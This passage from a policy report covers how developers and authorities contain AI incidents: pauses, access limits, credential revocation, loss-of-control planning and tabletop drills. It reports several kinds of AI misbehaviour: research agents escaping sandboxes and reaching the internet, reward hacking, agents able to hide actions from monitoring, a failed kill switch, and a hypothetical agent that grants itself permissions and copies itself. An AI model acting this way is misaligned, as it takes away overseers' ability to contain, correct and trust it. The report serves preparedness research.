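Suppose the city's controller uses a model that its developer hosts and sells access to. The developer can restrict access, return to an earlier version, revoke credentials or pause the model. Whether a government can compel the developer to do any of these is a separate legal question. Each option also has drawbacks for customers who did nothing wrong.

**Restricting access** can mean blocking one customer, a group of customers or one kind of request. OpenAI restricted some uses of Astra, the first model it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving a small group of testers the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first and refusing a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts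 to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other filters, partly because some attempts still get past the model itself.

The restrictions also stop some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would prevent agencies and businesses from fixing some weaknesses in their own systems. After an attack on the water works, its security staff might be unable to use the model to find the flaw the criminal exploited. A list of trusted defenders would help, but the works would have to join it before the attack.

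OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions and can interrupt a task automatically. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action, but when a company has connected the model to its own software, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. A water controller runs day and night, so a waterworks that used such a model would need a fallback that could take over without notice.

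**Rolling back** means returning to an earlier version of the model. This can help with the controller error if a recent update introduced the fault. It does little to stop a criminal, who could probably use the earlier version too. An earlier version may also have faults that the developer has since fixed. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. A customer who went back from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid a minor error might make a control incident more likely.

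**Revoking credentials** takes away the passwords, keys or tokens an agent uses to act. It is one of the fastest options because the works can revoke credentials it issued without waiting for the developer. The amount of disruption depends on how the works set up its accounts. If one key gives the AI system access to chlorine dosing, customer billing and staff rotas, revoking it interrupts all three. With separate keys, the works could cut off the system's access to dosing without affecting its access to billing and rotas.

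**Pausing** a model stops every use of it, harmful or legitimate. The developer may not know which essential services would stop. A water utility, for example, might run a controller that it bought from a supplier, and may never have dealt with the developer. Suppliers could tell developers which products support essential services, so that developers could warn those services before a pause when there is time.

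Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements to AI security. Incident-response playbooks that account for AI supply chains ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, though RAND had the paper independently reviewed. The ranking reflects expert opinion and does not measure what playbooks achieve, but a list of suppliers and phone numbers would plausibly be cheap to produce.

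### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The companies call the practice tasks and the software around them "environments". The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later updates and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

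| Company and time | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments it used for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI, July | Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or use internet tools | Resumed task by task |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
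| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |

These pauses show that a developer can stop research for days or weeks. None involved switching off a model that customers were already using, so they don't show what would happen if hospitals and water utilities lost a model for that long. Both companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart.

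OpenAI's summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), on four other unnamed services. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests while it improved its isolation and monitoring. It said the cost and the delays to research were great, and estimated that monitoring models added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

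Despite these improvements, a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then made repairs and resumed on 1 October, this time without internet access during training.

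The usefulness of a pause therefore depends on what the developer does during it. In its second pause, OpenAI found good evidence that its systems had still been insecure, which it probably would not have found by simply waiting. Outsiders have less evidence that the systems are secure now. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

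Anthropic had started before the summer's incidents. In February, while training a model called Mythos Preview, it saw signs of reward hacking, such as notes the model wrote to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that had not learned to do this. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of its environments, some of which rewarded cheating or set tasks that didn't work. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

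Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to test whether bad environments affect a model's behaviour. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Another AI model simulated all the tools in these tests, so real systems might have given different results. But the experiment suggests that, after an agent escapes, source control may include repairing how the developer trains its models. Such repairs would not help against a criminal who used a model working as intended.

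Anthropic also built an automatic monitor as a narrower alternative to a pause. When a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends that task and alerts a person, while other tests can continue. This disrupts less work than stopping everything, but unlike a pause, it depends on detecting the escape.

Stopping a model disrupts outsiders least before release, when no customer depends on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding a model back helps against misuse by customers and errors in their services. It helps less against control incidents, which can start in testing, as OpenAI's July attack did. Anthropic likewise said in November that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks, according to Exame's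 *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It had also delayed a stage of its training to strengthen security.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

All the developer's options become weaker once it releases a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the files and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor use or cut off access. The developer can remove the files from its website, but this doesn't delete existing copies or stop people from sharing them. It can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. Stolen weights create the same problem, except that the developer may not know who has them.

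If the criminal in the water example used a downloaded model, source control would depend mostly on the works and the police. If the controller used one, the works or its supplier would have to hear about the fault and then replace the faulty version themselves. If an escaped agent could run on a model with public weights, isolating one copy would not prevent somebody else from starting another.

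Users can also change a downloaded model, including its safeguards, so a developer has to take its most important precautions before release. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. Filtering makes a later recall less necessary, but it only helps with dangers the developer anticipated.

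The same independence can be useful in an emergency. If a developer pauses its model, a copy running on a utility's own computers can keep working. Similarly, Hugging Face could still use an open-weight model when commercial models refused to help with its investigation. A water utility could keep an open-weight model as a fallback for reading logs or planning deliveries. It would have to test and secure the model without much help from the developer, so this suits large utilities better than small ones.

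### When regaining control is extremely costly or impossible

In the water example, the developer finds its agent and isolates it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), considers cases where this might fail. Its definition of loss of control is broader than Gruetzemacher's and covers situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

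Researchers found that firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary security tools are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI system that is out of control, and that better containment depends on progress in technical AI safety. Containment may also fail if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Open-weight models make detection harder because people can use and modify them without oversight. As of July 2025, no clear thresholds existed for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

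Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures, set clear rules for escalating problems, and practise using them. The Hugging Face break-in supports the concern about ordinary security but is weaker evidence about catastrophic loss of control, because responders stopped the agents.

Gruetzemacher wants response plans only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible. For cases where it would be impossible, he recommends preparing in advance to make them less likely. For example, power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass remotely. He hopes measures like this would turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

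Cases where regaining control is impossible are beyond any plan, shared or specialised. They are also hard to recognise, because officials who can't stop a system today don't know whether they will find a way later. If they declare the case impossible too early, they may give up on one they could have contained. The category is therefore more useful for deciding what to build in advance than for labelling an emergency. Gruetzemacher notes that impossible cases would not all be catastrophic, so people might still need food, water and medical care afterwards.

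He sorts containable cases by how drastic the response has to be. In Class 0, which would include the water example, responders disrupt no more than a single data centre. In Class 1, they restrict important infrastructure, such as networks or groups of data centres. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure, such as power across wide areas, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He reserves Class 2 responses for cases where humanity is about to lose its power to decide its own future.

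He suggests choosing between these classes by comparing the damage from the incident with the damage containment would cause. This is a reasonable test of proportion, but officials should not wait until the incident has done as much damage as containment would. Somani and colleagues' warning about resources implies that a system may be easiest to contain while it has done little harm. Officials would then have to act on an estimate of what it might do next. Gruetzemacher also wants extremely confident verification before a Class 2 shutdown, though he acknowledges that officials may not get it quickly.

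A shared plan would need special procedures, and probably other countries' help, to authorise or carry out a shutdown of this kind. But much of the work that followed would be familiar. If officials cut the power to contain an AI system, the water works would again have to warn people, send tankers and run its equipment by hand. Nearby cities would be in the same position, though, and the emergency might last for weeks. Gruetzemacher expects preparations to resemble ordinary plans for supplying food and water, but at national scale. He says researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no government has used their findings to improve its resilience.

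These preparations could also affect whether officials use source control in time. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can live through it. Similarly, a manager at the water works who has no spare operators on call may leave a suspicious controller running and hope the alarm was false, instead of disconnecting it at once.

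## What have drills for AI incidents tested?

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing gaps in preparation. A drill could show managers at the water works, months before an emergency, that they have no spare operators on call. By talking through their decisions, participants will usually find out if two officials each believe they are in charge, or if nobody has a night-time number for an AI developer. They may also notice that they took an hour to agree on a public warning.

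Tabletop drills don't test whether a containment measure would work, because nobody carries it out. A participant announces that the developer has shut down the agent, and the facilitator decides whether the shutdown succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Engineers find such faults by testing the switch, much as OpenAI had agents try to escape from its research systems before it resumed training in October 2026.

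### The first federal exercises and the playbook

On 13 June 2024, CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. It ran the exercise through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants told Axios that an attack on such a system would require a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

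They also needed common terms. Clayton Romans of the JCDC told CyberScoop that an AI cyber incident could threaten the AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. He wanted companies new to this work to build a shared understanding with companies the JCDC already knew. A shared vocabulary is the least demanding kind of single framework and a sensible aim for a first exercise.

More than 90 experts attended the second exercise, at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of the JCDC's AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, a guide to how government, industry and foreign partners should work together. CISA later said the two exercises had helped refine the playbook.

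The second exercise is the clearest public example of a drill that tested a written playbook for AI incidents. But the playbook covers security incidents, not ordinary malfunctions. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* concern information sharing, response plans and cooperation, and none involves measuring whether the playbook helped anyone respond faster.

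### An attack from an unknown source

RAND runs a series of two-hour games called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a disputed term that often means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. According to Girven, the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives a total in the hundreds.

Robot Insurgency is the scenario most relevant to the question of a single framework. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

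In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players must recommend a response although nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are still spreading, but nobody knows why.

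The players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

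This is the best evidence from a drill against using one procedure for every incident, but the clearest conflict was over military and diplomatic action. The players also found steps they could take whoever was responsible. They would strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but isolating a data centre could do harm, since a hospital might depend on it. Los Angeles, however, would need to get driverless cars off its roads whether or not the US government blamed China, and a base plan could cover that.

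Players in all four runs doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a wide scale. They wanted to know which systems to switch off first and how to reach the companies that owned them. Many also thought the agents had spread so far by the second turn that an effective response might be nearly impossible. These questions are useful for planners, but the game could not settle them because nobody tried to shut anything down.

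Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. In two runs, they disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Everyone in those discussions agreed that the government needed to plan its public messages.

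Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had one official and 11 analysts, so the players' choices in that run may be a poor guide to what a real government would do. The players had no ready-made playbook. The main suspects were China, terrorists and a rogue agent, and the attacker was rogue agents in every run, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary malfunctions.

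### Misuse by criminals and states

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises on criminal misuse of AI. RAND Europe worked on them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and in each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

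The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because they had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Attribution was not among the six issues that dominated their discussions, so knowing the cause would not have removed this delay. An escalation trigger based on the number or severity of attacks might have shortened it.

The officials also depended on the developer's account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. The officials preferred to give specific, practical information to the most exposed organisations rather than issue a broad public alert. That works for a cyberattack on known targets, but it would not reach most of the people drinking a city's unsafe water.

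RAND also ran seven Societal Warfare games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China stirs up public anger over AI safety and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games says that players struggled to decide in time because they had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough knowledge of the systems involved. An annex on misbehaving models would be of little use to local officials here, because AI is mostly the grievance and the target.

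Other games in the series covered different hazards. Another RAND *Infinite Potential* report, on loss of control, draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, in scenarios that included energy crises in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in the Viral Uplift scenario, about biological risk, wanted better disease surveillance and early warning. A cyber team would have little use for either. Smith and colleagues planned to compare results across scenarios to find playbooks useful in several of them, which could help planners decide what belongs in a base plan.

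The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an exercise with members of two US House committees on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that the lawmakers played the US government, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The game was set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that, in the game, suspected Chinese attacks hit American ports, freight railways and airports, and that some used prompt injection against AI systems. Participants struggled to decide which networks to defend first and how to coordinate with the companies that ran them. An AI opponent can react to the players' moves, so organisers could use one to practise containing an AI system that adapts to attempts to contain it.

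Some exercises had broader purposes. On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon and gave them a scenario in which an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, written by the Army's press office, says the aim was to find existing AI tools that the Army could use for defence. In Canada, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the think tank held with the Privy Council Office in spring 2025 for people from government, universities and business.

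### What the developers have rehearsed

Some AI companies were already running exercises when the US agencies recommended drills in October 2026. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have privately worked through what would happen after a catastrophe, according to an Axios report summarised in NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. They mostly imagine a cyberattack that disrupts banking, internet access, electricity or water. In some scenarios a swarm of agents escapes from a company's test environment, and in others a person finds a new way to misuse an available model.

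A good test of a single framework would use similar effects with different causes, as these scenarios do. But little is public about the exercises. OpenAI confirmed only that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said it did not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has said whether its teams used the same procedure for both causes or knew the cause when they started.

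Much of the planning seems to be about politics. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* says the planning centres on worst cases and on preparing to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules. Such preparation would not ensure that a company has someone ready to answer a call from, for example, a water utility.

The same article is an example of how easily people confuse the causes of AI incidents. It says that "rogue AI agents" reportedly hit two South Korean banks, but then describes an attacker who used AI tools. NDTV describes the suspect as a hacker who allegedly used those tools to steal customer data, which would be misuse.

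### The comparison that is missing

| Exercise | Cause in the scenario | Uncertainty about the cause | Written procedure under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC exercises, from June 2024 | Cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system | Not a stated objective | Draft playbook, in the second exercise |
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Rogue AI agents | Organisers withheld the cause until the second turn | None |
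| Societal Warfare, 2025–26 | Chinese influence campaign and physical attacks | Players struggled with attribution | None reported |
| FlowGPT exercises, published in 2026 | Criminal misuse | Not among the main issues | None reported |
| US Army exercise, April 2026 | Adversary using AI | None reported | None reported |
| Taiwan exercise, July 2026 | Suspected Chinese cyberattacks | Players had a suspect | None reported |
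| Developers' exercises, reported in October 2026 | Escaped agents or misuse | Not public | Not public |

Robot Insurgency hid the cause from players but gave them no procedure to follow. The second JCDC exercise had a procedure, but it covered only security incidents. No publicly known drill has had responders use one plan for misuse, malfunction and loss of control without telling them which they faced. Drills therefore haven't tested whether a single framework would work better than separate plans.

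As far as is publicly known, none of these exercises had two governments practise warning each other about an escaped AI agent. The JCDC exercises included international participants, but their stated aim was to improve cooperation on security incidents.

### A drill that would test the claim

A better test would give every team the same opening signs but vary the hidden cause. Suppose pharmacists at three hospitals notice that an AI agent has been sending them orders with the wrong doses, and its log shows that it contacted an unfamiliar computer overnight. Each sign would have an innocent or sinister explanation, depending on the version of the drill.

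| Hidden cause | Why the doses are wrong | What the unfamiliar computer is |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal with a stolen staff password told the agent to change the orders, and plans to demand money | The criminal's computer |
| Malfunction | A software update made the agent confuse two units of measurement | The supplier's new server |
| Control incident | The agent gave itself permission to rewrite orders so that it could clear a backlog | A rented machine where the agent has started a copy of itself |

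Each team would include hospital staff, the agent's supplier, the model's developer, health officials and police. Organisers would choose the cause at random. Half the teams would use one base plan with annexes for each cause, and the other half three separate plans. A team should play only once, because on a second attempt it would look for the trick.

Participants should get evidence about the cause only when they ask the right organisation for it. For example, the supplier could explain the new server within minutes, but only if the hospital called. Organisers might also add a misleading clue, such as an early news report blaming a foreign state.

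The clock would start at the first wrong order, even if the team took an hour to recognise an incident. Observers would then record three times:

- **Time to warn.** When do pharmacists, and other hospitals that use the agent, learn that its orders may be wrong?
- **Time to contain.** When do wrong orders stop reaching patients, and when does the team cut off whatever is producing them?
- **Time to hand over.** When do the people who must finish the job have the case and the evidence? These would be the police for the criminal, the supplier's engineers for the faulty update and the developer's safety team for the agent.

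Observers would also count harmful mistakes, such as deleting logs or withdrawing the agent from hospitals where it was working safely and staff had no fallback. Otherwise a team that switched everything off immediately would get the best score. Some runs should be false alarms, in which the doses are correct but a pharmacist's screen displays them wrongly, so that teams don't learn to expect a disaster every time.

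If the case for a single plan is right, teams using it should warn people sooner than teams with separate plans, because they can start without choosing a plan. They should also contain the incident and hand it over at least as quickly. If they warn people sooner but take longer to contain the agent, planners could use one warning procedure for all incidents and keep separate procedures for source control. If teams with separate plans do as well on warning and better on everything else, the single plan has failed the test.

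Four teams for each combination of plan and cause would make 24 runs. This number is realistic, since RAND had run 52 games by October 2025, although hospital staff and police officers would be harder to assemble than analysts. The results would still be rough. If the standard deviation of teams' warning times was 30 minutes, a gap of less than about 25 minutes between the averages for the two kinds of plan could easily be chance. Differences between the three causes would be even harder to detect.

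The containment time would measure only how long a team took to make a decision and reach somebody who could act on it. To test whether containment works, engineers would need a copy of the hospital's system with an agent running inside it. They could then revoke the agent's credentials and check whether it had stopped.

Organisers could start with a smaller test that uses an existing scenario. Smith and colleagues suggested that future runs of Robot Insurgency might give players ready-made playbooks to criticise, or a way to identify the attacker quickly. RAND could give the playbooks to only half the groups and change the attacker between runs.
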